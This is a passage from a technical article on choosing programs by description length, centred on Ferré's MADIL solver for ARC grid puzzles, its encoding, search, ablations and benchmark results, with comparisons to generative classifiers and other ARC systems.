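Joint encoding helps a search find useful parts, and conditional encoding doesn't reward needless restrictions. Ferré's 2023 system uses both. It first searches for the model with the shortest joint length. It then tries removing details from the input description one at a time, and keeps each removal that shortens the conditional length without making a correct prediction wrong. In his example puzzle, every known input grid has height 10. The first stage writes this height into the model, which then rejects a grid of height 12 even if height doesn't affect the answer. The second stage removes the height requirement.

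In the toy language, the second stage would end in a tie, since both limits take 18 bits. The tie breaks if the code changes slightly, so that a single 0 bit means "no limit" and a 1 followed by 3 bits gives a limit as before. The joint totals are then 34 bits with the limit of 32 and 40 bits without a limit, so the first stage adopts the limit. The conditional totals are 19 bits with the limit and 16 without it, so the second stage drops it, and the model can now handle 40. The same happens with any detail of the input description that the output rule doesn't need, because under conditional encoding that detail takes up bits and saves none.

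The second stage must keep the details that the output rule needs. In the date example, it can safely relax "digit" to "any character". But if it also removed the lengths of the three parts, there would be 21 ways to cut eight characters into three parts, and naming the right one would take another log₂ 21 ≈ 4.4 bits per example. Ferré's conditional length similarly adds bits when a description allows several readings of an input and the right one is not first on the model's list.

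The measured benefit is modest. In the 2023 experiments, 102 models fitted all the examples of their puzzle. With the second stage, 94 of them also solved the test cases, and without it 91 did. In the 2025 version, Ferré switched off both this stage and a check that the model can parse the test inputs, and the system no longer solved 6 of 71 puzzles. Most of the models evidently worked on the test inputs without being relaxed, perhaps because puzzle designers make test inputs that resemble the examples. New inputs in a user's spreadsheet may not resemble the examples.

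Relaxing "digit" to "any character" also has a drawback, because the model will then rearrange "unknown!" as if it were a date. A system could avoid this by keeping both versions, using the narrow one to warn about odd inputs and the relaxed one to compute outputs.

### Inputs that nobody observed

Sometimes only the outputs are available. A linguist has the forms of a verb but not the abstract stem behind them, and a child sees drawings but not the instructions that would produce them. Ellis, Solar-Lezama and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Unsupervised Learning by Program Synthesis*, treat such data as the output of an unknown program that ran on unknown inputs, and infer both. In the notation used here, they look for the program f and the inputs x₁ to xₙ that minimise

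$$L(f) + \sum_i \big[\,L(x_i) + L(y_i \mid f(x_i))\,\big]$$

The three terms are the length of the program, the length of each inferred input, and the bits needed to correct any difference between the program's output and the data.

The code for inputs is fixed in advance, but the input bits no longer cancel when programs are compared, because different programs need different inputs to produce the same data. Counting these bits also rules out the trivial program that copies its input to its output. That program is very short and can reproduce anything, but each of its inputs is as long as the data it reproduces. To give the shortest total description, a program has to contain what the observations have in common, so that the inputs need to encode only how they differ.

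Ellis and colleagues write a grammar for the candidate programs and translate the whole problem into logical and arithmetical constraints. A general-purpose solver finds a program and inputs that satisfy them. The researchers then require the next solution to be shorter, and repeat this until the solver can't find one.

The first test used the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test, a set of 23 problems that each require telling two classes of simple drawings apart. A parser turned each drawing into a list of shapes with their sizes, positions and relations of touching or containment. The programs steer a pen that moves, turns and draws shapes. The system learned one program from a pair of drawings. It draws a shape, moves some distance, draws the same shape at another size, moves the same distance and draws it again. Listing the three shapes separately takes twelve numbers per drawing, but the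 program takes only six as input: the shape, the distance, the second size, the starting direction and two coordinates for the starting point. The distance is given only once because the equal spacing is part of the program.

To classify a new drawing, the system measures how many bits the drawing adds to the description of each class's examples and picks the class with the smaller increase. With three examples of each class, this method had a higher average accuracy than any of the baselines. These included a variant of LeNet5 (a small neural network from the 1990s) trained on 2,000 examples and a classifier trained on the pixel features of 10,000. The parser might have accounted for much of this advantage, so Ellis and colleagues also gave a conventional classifier features from the same parses and the same six examples, and it was less accurate than their system. They do not claim to have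 solved the test, since their programs cannot rotate a shape, for instance, and the parser makes occasional mistakes.

The second test was on English verbs. The data were five forms of each verb, written as sounds, and the hidden input was the stem. The system assigned each form a 0.1 probability of being irregular. A regular form therefore takes −log₂ 0.9 = 0.15 bits beyond the stem, while an irregular one takes 3.3 bits plus the bits to spell it out. The solver could not handle all 2,500 training verbs at once, so the system drew many small samples, learned a program from each, and kept the one that best fitted the full training set. With samples of seven verbs, it consistently found the regular past-tense rule, which adds "id" after t or d, "d" after other voiced sounds and "t" otherwise.

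The program divided verbs into stem and ending with an error rate of 3.16 per cent, compared with 16.43 per cent for Morfessor, a standard tool for splitting words. Ellis and colleagues call this comparison a sanity check, because they had specified in advance that verbs take only suffixes and which words share a stem. The program missed patterns that its grammar could not express. For example, it predicted "gleed" for the invented verb "glee", but not the plausible alternative "gled".

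### Generative and discriminative learning

In statistics, this is the choice between generative and discriminative models. A generative model assigns probabilities to inputs and outputs together, while a discriminative model assigns probabilities only to outputs for given inputs. Taking −log₂ of these probabilities gives the joint and conditional code lengths, respectively. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) explains that generative models make stronger assumptions, because they must also describe the inputs, but can handle missing data and hidden variables. The hidden stems and drawing instructions are examples of such variables.

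The best-known argument for the discriminative approach is the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's maxim that one should "never solve a more general problem as an intermediate step". Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, tested it by comparing naive Bayes, which fits the joint probability of inputs and outputs, with logistic regression, which fits the probability of outputs given inputs. Both can express the same decision rules. With unlimited data, logistic regression's error is at least as low as that of naive Bayes. But with n input features, logistic regression may need a number of examples proportional to n to approach its lowest error, while naive Bayes can approach its own with a number proportional to log n.

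The logarithm arises because naive Bayes estimates the probabilities for each feature separately, by counting. The chance that a given estimate is badly off shrinks exponentially with more examples. Doubling the number of features doubles the number of estimates that could be wrong, but a fixed number of further examples offsets the added risk. The result also requires, among other conditions on the data, that a fair share of the features carry information about the class. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2023) extends the result to more than two classes.

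This result favours describing the inputs when examples are few, as they usually are in program induction. But the theorem concerns naive Bayes, and later evidence is less clear-cut. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, trained text classifiers from scratch on nine data sets. With 12-layer networks, generative models did better when examples were scarce. With one-layer networks, every method was close to guessing when examples were scarce, and only the discriminative one improved with more data. A small network may lack the capacity to describe whole texts. According to *Inference with Discriminative Posterior* (2008), fitting the joint probability predicts better if the family of models contains the true distribution, and fitting the conditional probability predicts better if it doesn't. That matches the toy example, where the joint criterion does well if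 the inputs really stay below 32.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) come close to testing the cancellation argument on neural networks in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. They trained the same kind of network in three ways to recognise toxic online comments, and measured each version's accuracy on the group of comments where it did worst. A network that learned only to predict the label from the text scored 35.7 per cent. One that also learned to predict the text, with the label placed after it, scored 35.4 per cent. When the label came first, so that the network had to predict the text from the label, the score rose to 61.4 per cent.

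The last two networks both model text and label together, and in theory the order doesn't affect the joint probability. In practice, describing the text on its own didn't change the predictions, much as an input description that the program never uses doesn't change which program is chosen. Making the description of the text depend on the label changed the predictions a great deal. Li and colleagues explain that a discriminative network can stop learning once a few misleading cues predict most labels, whereas a network that has to account for the whole text must learn the other features too.

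These gains are on unusual inputs, and the toy model also failed on an unusual input, 40. A generative classifier gives every text some probability under each label, so it can compare the labels even when the text is improbable under all of them, whereas the toy model's limit of 32 gives 40 no probability at all. The gain on the worst group came with a drop in accuracy on ordinary comments, from 91.4 to 79.8 per cent.

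## How does joint encoding find a program for a grid puzzle?

Ferré developed his version of joint encoding for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles with coloured grids. François Chollet, an AI researcher, published ARC in 2019 to test how efficiently a system learns new skills, which he considers a better measure of intelligence than its performance at any single skill. Each task shows an average of 3.3 pairs of input and output grids, and then an input grid without its output. A grid has up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and every cell has one of ten colours. The solver has to find the rule and produce the missing grid. One wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong, though contests allow two or three attempts.

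ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*, written for entrants to a contest on these puzzles, gives a miniature example. Every input is a 2-by-2 grid with one coloured cell, and the output is the same grid filled with that colour. Real tasks are larger, and each has its own rule, such as moving an object, extending lines, removing noise or sorting objects by size. The original corpus has 1,000 tasks: 400 for developers to study, 400 for evaluation and 200 that stay secret. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder set in the same format.

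People explaining how to solve a grid puzzle typically first describe what to expect in the input grid, then say how to build the output from what they find there. Ferré's models have the same two parts. He introduced the approach in *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021), and the current system is called MADIL, short for "MDL-based AI".

### Patterns that run both ways

In one ARC task, coloured lines cut each input grid into four quarters. The top-left quarter contains a shape, and the other three are empty. The output has no lines and shows the shape in their colour, mirrored to the right and downwards so that it fills all four quarters.

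A conventional program for this task crops the top-left quarter, recolours the shape, mirrors the result to the right, and then mirrors that downwards. Ferré's approach instead splits the input into parts and builds the output from them. The input has a background colour, a line colour and four quarters. The first quarter has a colour and a mask, which records the cells that the shape covers. The output has the same background colour and a symmetrical arrangement of one shape, with the mask from the first quarter and the input's line colour. Once both grids are split up this way, no calculation remains, because the input's parts already include every part of the output.

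The tool for taking grids apart is a pattern. A pattern P relates a whole v to its parts v₁ to vₖ, and the parts must determine the whole:

$$v = P(v_1, \dots, v_k)$$

Building a whole from its parts always gives exactly one result, as when a colour and a mask give a coloured shape. Parsing, which takes a whole apart, may return a list of possible decompositions. For example, a grid may be symmetrical in more than one way, or either of two colours might be its background.

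Patterns can nest inside one another. For example, in a 2-by-2 grid with three red cells and one black cell, the first pattern splits the grid into the background colour, black, and the non-background cells. A second pattern splits those cells into their colour, red, and a three-cell mask.

MADIL also has ordinary functions, which run in one direction only. The area of a shape is a function, because the area doesn't determine the shape. Cropping doesn't work well as either a function or a pattern. As a function it would need a position and a size, and there are too many combinations to try. As a pattern it would have to guess a larger grid from a smaller one, which is infeasible. But if the larger grid is known, the program can look for places where the smaller grid occurs in it and read off the position and size. Ferré therefore lets some patterns, called dependent patterns, take a known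 value as a parameter.

When a whole has no fixed number of parts, such as a grid with several objects, a pattern can return a sequence, and other patterns then apply to each item. In one task, lines divide every input into an array of single-colour blocks, 4 by 4 in the first example. One pattern extracts the array of blocks, another extracts the colour of each block, and a third turns the array of colours into a small grid. The output is the mirror image of that grid.

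A model is a tree of patterns whose branches end in unknowns or expressions. An unknown, written "?", stands for any value of the right type. An expression computes a value from constants, functions and named parts. A task model is the complete program for one puzzle. It joins an input model to an output model, whose expressions can refer to any named part of the input model.

### Predicting, describing and creating

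One of a task model's three uses is to predict an output. MADIL parses the input grid with the input model, puts the parts it finds into the output model's expressions, and builds the output grid. If the output model still contains unknowns, the program has to fill in their values, and many outputs are possible.

Joint encoding describes an example by parsing both grids. It parses the input first, because expressions in the output model need values from the input before the model can be compared with the output grid. The search for a model relies on these descriptions, because it has to score models that are still too vague to predict anything.

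The third use is to create new examples. The program fills the input model's unknowns with random values of the right type to make a new input grid, then builds the matching output. Ferré notes that teachers often check pupils' understanding by asking them to make up examples, though he has not evaluated his system this way.

### Counting the bits

Without any model, a grid with h rows and w columns takes

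$$L(g) = L(h) + L(w) + hw\log_2 10$$

bits. The first two terms state the height and the width, each in the Elias code without rounding, 2 log₂ n + 1. The third gives every cell one of ten colours. For a 10-by-10 grid, the height and width take 7.6 bits each and the cells take 332.2, so the total is about 347 bits. The largest grid that ARC allows takes 3,011.

With a model, the code length depends on how each value arises. A value that fills an unknown takes the bits of its own code. A value that an expression computes takes no bits, since the receiver can compute it too. A value that a pattern builds from parts takes only the bits for those parts, and the code for each part can use the parts before it.

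Suppose the 10-by-10 grid shows a blue shape on a black background. If all colours are equally likely and each cell of the mask takes one bit, the background colour takes 3.3 bits, the shape's colour takes 3.2 because only nine colours remain, and the mask takes 115.3, including its height and width. The grid then takes 122 bits instead of 347. If the mask is a full rectangle, the encoding needs only its size and position instead of the hundred cells, and the total falls much further.

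Often a model can describe the same grid in several ways, and the shortest description counts. The length of an example (x, y) is therefore

$$L(x, y \mid M) = \min_{d}\; L(d \mid M)$$

where d runs over the joint descriptions of the two grids. The same rule settles what counts as an object. If the model mentions a single object and the grid contains several, the 2023 version usually picks the largest, because this leaves the fewest cells to encode separately.

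Ferré also computes the length of the model, in three stages. The first stage encodes the number of symbols in the model, again in the Elias code. Unknowns, patterns, functions, constants and references to named parts each count as one symbol, so a vector whose first coordinate is x + 1 and whose second is unknown has five: the vector pattern, the addition, x, 1 and "?". The second stage picks out one of the N well-formed trees of that size, which takes log₂ N bits. The computer can find N without listing the trees, because the number for each size follows from the numbers for smaller sizes. The third stage encodes the constants and the named part that each reference points to. A reference takes log₂ of the number of parts of a suitable type, so pointing to one of eight colours takes 3 bits.

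A task model solves its puzzle when the outputs take zero bits to encode, which means that every part of every output is either a constant or the result of an expression. If the model can parse an input in several ways, the correct output must also follow from the parse that the program ranks first, because nothing indicates which of the other parses to use for a new input.

### Two rectangles and twelve steps

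Ferré (2023) works through task b94a9452. Each of its three example inputs shows a small square on top of a larger one, against a black background. The sizes, colours and positions vary. The output is the grid cropped to the larger square, with the two squares' colours swapped.

This earlier version used a simpler language. A grid was either a repeating tile or a stack of layers on a background, with each layer holding a single-colour object at some position. A description could be incomplete, in which case the code also included the number of cells it got wrong and listed each one as a one-cell object.

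The input model that the system learned is "two full rectangles on a black background", with unknowns for the size of the grid and for the position, size and colour of each rectangle. The output model has no unknowns at all:

| Part of the output | Expression | Value in the first example |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the grid | size of the lower rectangle | 4 by 4 |
| Background colour | colour of the upper rectangle | yellow |
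| Rectangle | the upper one, in the colour of the lower one | 2 by 2, red |
| Its position | upper position minus lower position | (2, 4) − (1, 3) = (1, 1) |

Positions give the row and column of the top-left corner, counted from zero. A volunteer in an earlier study described the solution to the same puzzle in very similar terms: an output the size of the large square, a small square of the same size as before, and the colours exchanged. The volunteer also wrote that the small square should keep its position from the input grid. That is right only if one measures from the corner of the large square, which the subtraction makes explicit.

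The lengths in bits are:

| | Input | Output | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 71.4 | 97.3 | 168.7 |
| Examples, each counted ten times | 2,355.2 | 0.0 | 2,355.2 |
| Total | 2,426.6 | 97.3 | 2,523.9 |

The system counts each of the three examples ten times, for a reason related to the model's size. Stating the unknowns in one input grid therefore takes 2,355.2 / 30, or about 78.5 bits. The outputs take no bits, so the model solves the task.

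The search started from a model with two unknowns, one for each grid, and reached this one in twelve refinements. At each step it chose the refinement that most reduced the normalised length, which is the sum of the input bits and the output bits, each divided by its initial value. The normalised length therefore starts at 2.

| Step | Refinement | Normalised length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Two unknown grids | 2.000 |
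| 1 | The input has layers on a background | 1.117 |
| 2 | The output has layers on a background | 0.272 |
| 3 | The input contains a rectangle (the lower one) | 0.179 |
| 4 | The output contains a rectangle | 0.101 |
| 5 | The output has the size of the lower rectangle | 0.079 |
| 6 | The input contains a second rectangle, on top of the first | 0.070 |
| 7 | The output's rectangle is the upper one in the colour of the lower one | 0.045 |
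| 8 | The output's background has the colour of the upper rectangle | 0.032 |
| 9 | The output's rectangle is at the difference of the two positions | 0.020 |
| 10 | The upper rectangle is full | 0.019 |
| 11 | The lower rectangle is full | 0.019 |
| 12 | The input's background is black | 0.019 |

The search first found the larger rectangle in the input grid, used it to explain the size of the output grid, and then returned to the input for the smaller rectangle. Step 6 reduced the normalised length by only 0.009, but steps 7, 8 and 9 all refer to the rectangle it introduced, and together they removed 0.050. Because the length includes the input bits, the search could favour step 6 before any expression used that rectangle.

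After step 9, the whole output was known. The last three steps only compressed the inputs.

The first two steps account for most of the fall, partly because the initial encoding was so long. The final input total of 2,426.6 bits was less than 2 per cent of its initial value, so the initial value was at least 124,000 bits, or more than 4,100 for each copy of an input grid. The 2025 formula never gives more than 3,011 bits for a grid of any permitted size. Measured from that baseline, the same twelve steps would have shown a smaller fall. The later figures are more informative about the search, because by then both grids had a background and the gains came from finding rectangles and relating them to each other.

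### How the search chooses a step

Candidate refinements come from the descriptions of the examples. At step 8, for instance, the output's background colour was still unknown. In the first example it was yellow, so the candidates included the constant "yellow" and any expression that evaluates to yellow there, such as the colour of the upper rectangle. The program made similar lists for the second and third examples and kept only the candidates that appeared in all three. Because the colours vary between examples, this eliminated the constant but kept the reference to the upper rectangle.

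To speed up the search, MADIL computes many expressions in advance and indexes them by value, so looking up "yellow" returns every stored expression that produces yellow. For a part of the grid that has not yet been broken into pieces, MADIL also proposes each pattern that can parse it. It estimates the total description length for every candidate by re-encoding only the part in question. For the hundred candidates with the best estimates, it parses the examples again and computes the true total, since a new model may allow a shorter description of the whole grid.

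Parsing also needs limits, because one grid can have a different description for every choice of background colour, every way of separating objects and every order of listing them. MADIL samples up to 100 descriptions of a grid and keeps the three shortest. For each of the three input descriptions, it keeps three output descriptions, so each example contributes at most nine joint descriptions to the search.

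Ferré proves two properties that make it reasonable to build models stepwise. First, any task model can be reached from the two unknowns by adding one pattern or expression at a time. Second, if a model cannot describe one of the examples, none of its refinements can either, so the search can discard the model and all its refinements. This second property holds because a refinement only replaces an unknown, which accepts any value of its type, with something more restrictive.

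The search can add a pattern whose parts are all unknown, measure the gain, and fill in the parts later. A function has no value until all its arguments have one, so the search has to find an expression such as "upper position minus lower position" all at once. Using patterns for more of the work shortens the expressions that the search has to find by trying combinations.

Some useful patterns save no bits by themselves. Splitting a position into a row and a column, for example, gives two numbers that together take as many bits as the position did, so a search that requires every step to save bits would never do it. MADIL therefore combines such a split with a refinement that it makes possible, such as "the row is x + 1 and the column is unknown", and evaluates the two as a single step.

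The search as described is greedy, taking the best refinement at every step and never going back. A person can try the same procedure by hand in *ARC MDL*, an online tool that Ferré provides with his code. The tool lists the possible refinements from most to least compressive, marks in red those that would increase the total description length, and shows how the current model describes each example and what it predicts.

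A greedy search can get stuck when the step that looked best leads to a model that no single refinement improves. This became more likely as the number of patterns and functions grew, and Ferré added Monte Carlo tree search, a method used in programs that play board games. It keeps a tree of the models it has visited. In each round it selects a promising model, adds the best few refinements of it to the tree, and runs a greedy search from one of them until nothing shortens the total description length. In games, this last stage often consists of random moves instead.

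The final model receives a value between 0 and 1, equal to 1 minus half its normalised length, and the program credits this value to all the models on the path that led there. When it chooses where to continue, it adds a bonus for models that it has rarely visited:

$$\bar{v} + \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

In this formula, v̄ is the average value a model has received so far, n is the number of visits to it and N is the number of visits to its parent. The first round is the old greedy search, and later rounds let the program recover from a bad choice. On a set of 71 evaluation tasks that versions of MADIL had solved, going back to greedy search alone reduced the number solved by four.

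The 2023 version of the system searches until no refinement shortens the total description length, even if the model already predicts every output correctly. The 2025 version stops as soon as it finds a model that predicts all the examples. On task b94a9452, that rule would have ended the search after step 9.

### Where the score departs from a code length

The score that guides MADIL is not the length of any message that a sender would transmit. The first departure is the tenfold count of the examples. Ferré calls the multiplier α the rehearsal factor, as if the system went over each example α times, and minimises

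$$L(M) + \alpha\,L(D \mid M)$$

with α = 10 in 2023 and α = 100 by default in 2025. Suppose a refinement adds 30 bits to the model and there are three examples. In an ordinary two-part code it must save more than 10 bits per example to be worth including. With α = 10 it has to save more than 1 bit, and with α = 100 more than a tenth of a bit.

The factor α weakens the prior's preference for short models. Dividing the whole expression by α doesn't change which model is chosen, but the model's length becomes L(M)/α, so its prior weight changes from 2^(−L(M)) to 2^(−L(M)/α). In an ordinary code, a model 100 bits longer than another starts out 2¹⁰⁰ times less probable. With α = 100, it starts out half as probable. On task b94a9452, the model makes up 42 per cent of the message if each example counts once, and under 7 per cent with α = 10.

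Ferré justifies the factor by the small number of examples. The three or so pairs in a task are a sample from a large set of pairs that would obey the same rule, and a program may save more bits than its own length over the whole set but not over three pairs. In the toy language, for example, the 30-bit program x(x + 3) + 7 needed four pairs before it gave a shorter encoding than the table. If every output counted ten times, one pair would be enough.

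The weakness of this argument is that copies contain no new evidence. Ten copies of three pairs rule out the same programs as the three pairs, so the factor helps a rule that fits them by accident as well as the true rule. Ferré warns that if α is too high, the search may favour overly complex models and overfit. Among models that describe the examples in equally many bits, however, the shortest still wins whatever the value of α. In the toy example, x + x would still have beaten x + 3 after the first pair.

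On the same 71 tasks, the system failed on six when each example counted once. It did as well with a factor of 10 as with a factor of 100. The search evidently needs some extra weight on the examples to build large enough models, but the exact factor matters little between 10 and 100.

The second departure is the normalised length, which keeps large input grids from dominating the search. Written out, it is

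$$\hat{L}(M) = \frac{L(\text{input model and inputs})}{L_0(\text{inputs})} + \frac{L(\text{output model and outputs})}{L_0(\text{outputs})}$$

where L₀ is the corresponding length under the initial model of two unknowns. Consider a puzzle with 20-by-20 inputs and 3-by-3 outputs. By the 2025 formula, an input takes 1,348 bits without a model and an output takes 38, so one output bit counts as much as 35 input bits.

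The exchange rate depends on the sizes of the grids, not on how informative each bit is. It also applies to the model, so a symbol in the output model counts 35 times as much as one of equal length in the input model. Code lengths therefore no longer correspond to probabilities, and a difference between two scores can't be read as a ratio of posterior probabilities.

The third departure is pruning, Ferré's name for the stage after the search that relaxes the input model by replacing details with unknowns. On task b94a9452, the 2023 version replaced three details that steps 10, 11 and 12 had added: the full mask of each rectangle and the black background. None of the task's test inputs required this, but the pruned model could also handle, for instance, a cross on top of a rectangle against a blue background.

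In 2023 Ferré used the conditional length to decide which details to remove. The 2025 version uses a simpler test. It replaces a pattern or constant in the input model with an unknown whenever the predictions stay as accurate. It doesn't do this in the output model, because each new unknown there would multiply the number of grids the model might produce, and the solver has only two or three attempts.

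## How well has joint encoding solved grid puzzles?

MADIL solves about a third of the puzzles its author studied while designing it, and about 15 per cent of those he never looked at. The first version, in October 2020, solved 5 of the 400 training tasks and none of the 400 evaluation tasks. A year later, *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* reported solving 29 and 6, and the 2023 version solved 96 and 23. Ferré's 2025 paper describes the version he entered in the 2024 ARC Prize contest and compares it with other programs on the same corpus.

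| System | Training tasks | Evaluation tasks | Secret tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADIL, 2021 | 7.3% | 1.5% | – |
| MADIL, 2023 | 24.0% | 5.8% | 2% |
| MADIL, 2024 contest entry | 32.1% | 15.1% | 7.0% |
| Icecuber | 44.7% | 30.8% | 20.6% |
| MindsAI (language model) | – | – | 55.5% |
| o3 (language model) | – | 82.8% | – |

The figures for the 2024 entry include partial credit for tasks with more than one test grid. MADIL solved 59 evaluation tasks completely, or 14.8 per cent.

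A richer language accounts for only part of the rise. Between March and May 2021, the number of solved training tasks went from 5 to 24, although the language of models stayed the same. Over the same period, the time limit rose from 2 seconds to as much as 120, the program began to try several readings of each grid, and Ferré improved the code lengths.

Icecuber, the program that won a 2020 contest on the machine-learning competition site Kaggle, works by brute force. For each task, it computes millions of grids by applying chains of up to four transformations from a set of 142 that its author wrote by hand. It then builds the output by stacking pieces from this collection of grids, and Ferré thinks this stacking is a key reason for its success.

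When Ferré reran Icecuber, it solved 117 evaluation tasks, about twice MADIL's 59. Both programs solved 43 of the tasks, MADIL alone solved 16, and Icecuber alone solved 74. If their successes were unrelated, the overlap would be about 17 tasks, so many of the same tasks are evidently easy for both programs. Still, running both would have solved 133 tasks.

People do much better than either program. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study in which 1,729 crowd-workers averaged 76 per cent on the training tasks and 64 per cent on the evaluation tasks.

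### Where ARC stands in late 2026

Language models have beaten all of these scores. MADIL scored 7 per cent in the 2024 contest, during which the best result rose from 33 to 55.5 per cent, according to ARC Prize (2024). OpenAI's o3 reached human-level scores at the end of that year, and its most expensive setting cost thousands of dollars per task.

High scores on the harder ARC-AGI-2 came a little later. The winning score on its private tasks was 24.03 per cent in 2025. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reported in December that Yi-Chia Chen had won with 91.25 per cent and that three other teams had scored above 85 per cent.

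ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, puts a program into interactive games without telling it the rules or the goal, so there are no pairs of inputs and outputs to compress. Under the organisers' standard set-up, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3 per cent. Astra scores 100 per cent with additional software that carries its reasoning over from one move to the next.

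Ferré's published scores are all on the original corpus. The system most similar to MADIL with a score on ARC-AGI-2 is AlexNot, which uses no neural networks. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe it as a search for the programs that best compress a data set. It solves 13.33 per cent of the public evaluation tasks, using 30 seconds of processor time for each. Combined with NVARC, the neural network that won the 2025 contest, it scored 31.53 per cent on the contest's leaderboard. Case and Danger report that the combination does better than either system alone.

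### Unequal knowledge and computation

These scores do not isolate the effect of choosing programs by description length, because the systems also differ in how much prior knowledge and computation they use. MindsAI trained a language model on a very large set of artificial ARC-like tasks. For each new task, it generated thousands of variants of the few examples and trained the model further on them. MADIL starts from a list of patterns and functions, runs on a single processor thread and treats each task separately.

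The 2026 contest entries ran on modest hardware but used a lot of prior knowledge. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. It ran for twelve hours on four graphics cards without internet access, using a language model with 176 billion parameters that was trained to program before it was given any of the puzzles. Copies of the model separately wrote and tested transformation programs, and another stage inspected and revised their answers. MADIL scored 7 per cent on an easier set of puzzles, so the gap between the systems is, if anything, wider than the difference in their scores. But the gap could be just as wide even if description length were the best way to choose among programs, because the language model can propose programs that MADIL cannot write.

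The comparison with Icecuber is also uneven. In 2023, MADIL had 30 primitives, while Icecuber had 142 and about 10,000 lines of code. Icecuber's author admitted that the program did not feel like a step towards general artificial intelligence.

A fairer comparison for the 2023 version of MADIL is a search program by Ainooson and colleagues, which has 52 primitives. It solved 104 training tasks and 26 evaluation tasks, slightly more than MADIL's 96 and 23, but took minutes per solved training task, whereas Ferré reports 4.6 seconds for MADIL. This is the best evidence that using description length saves computation, though the two programs also search different languages, which could explain part of the difference.

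Low cost no longer distinguishes MADIL from neural networks. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch, without pretraining on text or code, in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It solved 44 per cent of the evaluation tasks, nearly three times MADIL's share. The conditions still differ, because the network learned from the examples of all the puzzles together, while MADIL used patterns that a person designed for grids.

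### Does description length lead the search to solutions?

On the 400 evaluation tasks, MADIL found 69 models that reproduced every example. It found 54 of them on the first greedy pass, before the tree search could correct any bad choices. About 80 per cent took at most 20 seconds of a three-minute budget. For a solved task, the search visited 45 models on average, and the solution was 11 refinements from the start.

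Of the 69 models, 57 were also correct on the test grids, 53 of them on the first attempt. In two more tasks, MADIL got the test grids right with a model that fitted only one of the two examples, bringing the total to 59.

The 57 correct models have 3 to 46 symbols, with an average of 15.2. Ferré argues that brute force could never find such models, since existing brute-force programs stop at a depth of three or four and only four of the correct models are that small. This comparison overstates the difference, because a symbol in MADIL does less than a transformation in the other programs. For example, the puzzle with the mirrored shape takes four transformations, but MADIL's model for it has 19 symbols as Ferré prints it.

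The number of refinements gives a better idea of the difficulty. If the program had to choose blindly among a hundred candidates at each of eleven steps, there would be 10²² possible paths. Many would reach the same model by applying the same refinements in a different order, but there would still be far too many to try. The count of 45 visited models understates MADIL's work, because at each step the program may re-encode the examples with each of a hundred refinements to choose one.

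All of these figures describe tasks that MADIL solved. If description length favored the wrong programs on some task, the search would usually fail, and the task would not be among the 69. Ferré also did not run the same language with a different score, which would have been the most direct test of description length.

In 2023, description length led to a solution quickly if it led to one at all, so more searching didn't help much. Doubling the time limit from 60 to 120 seconds didn't solve any more training tasks, and neither did keeping three models at each step instead of one.

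Ferré's ablations, which weaken one part of the system at a time, are more informative. He ran them on the 71 solved evaluation tasks.

| Change | Tasks lost |
|---|---|
| Expressions may contain only one symbol | 27 |
| The program samples one description of a grid, not up to 100 | 19 |
| It keeps only the shortest description, not the best three | 6 |
| Each example counts once, not 100 times | 6 |
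| No relaxing of the input model and no check on test inputs | 6 |
| Greedy search only | 4 |
| Only the most promising refinement gets a full evaluation | 3 |

Sampling only one description of a grid loses 19 tasks. This is the closest these results come to testing description length itself, because the program has no other descriptions to compare and must take the first it finds. Sampling ten descriptions instead of a hundred loses at most one task. The last row also supports using description length as a guide, because the refinement with the best estimated length was good enough in 68 of 71 tasks.

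Without the rehearsal factor, which gives the examples extra weight, MADIL still solved 65 of the 71 tasks. The ablations were unlikely to reveal improvements because MADIL had already solved every task in this sample. However, considering between 30 and 100 candidate expressions instead of 1,000 let it solve one more task, because it left more time for the search.

### From grids to spreadsheet columns

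To test whether the method works outside grids, Ferré applied the 2023 version to 14 spreadsheet tasks from Sumit Gulwani's 2011 paper, which led to FlashFill. Each task has two to six examples, and Ferré added three to six test cases. He replaced the patterns, the functions and their code lengths, and left the rest of the method unchanged.

In the new language, a cell is either empty or consists of a token with more text on each side. A token is a fixed string or a simple type such as a run of digits. The language also has alternatives and conditions. One task is to join three numbers with hyphens, where the first may be missing from the input. The learned model finds the numbers, writes "425" if the first is missing, and adds the hyphens.

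MADIL found models that fitted all the examples in 11 of the 14 tasks, usually within a second. Only 5 of these models passed every test case. Three others failed one test each, in one case because the file extension "mp4" contains a digit, unlike the extensions in the examples. The input description was presumably too narrow, as with the limit of 32 in the toy language.

In another task, the inputs were dates in various formats, and the examples fitted two rules, one that output the day and one that output the last two digits of the year. A further task had a deliberate typo in its examples.

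The experiment shows that the search procedure is not specific to coloured grids, but 14 tasks are too few to establish that MADIL is competitive on spreadsheets, and the language had no equivalent of FlashFill's loops. Ferré expects that adding loops and some common functions would be enough for MADIL to catch up.

### When a wrong model fits

Ferré also examined training tasks that MADIL failed. In 21 of them, it found a model that fitted all the examples but gave a wrong answer on at least one test grid. The main cause was contrived expressions that happened to compensate for a wrong way of dividing up the grids. The earliest versions had the same problem. In two tasks, the program computed a height from an object's position instead of subtracting a constant from another height. An accidental rule can also pass the test, as when the 2021 version solved one task through a correlation that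 the puzzle's designer probably never intended.

An expression can easily match a few examples by accident. If a thousand candidate expressions each gave one of ten colours at random, about one would match three examples, and about ten would match two. MADIL considers up to a thousand expressions, and Ferré found more contrived ones when there were fewer examples or when he allowed longer expressions.

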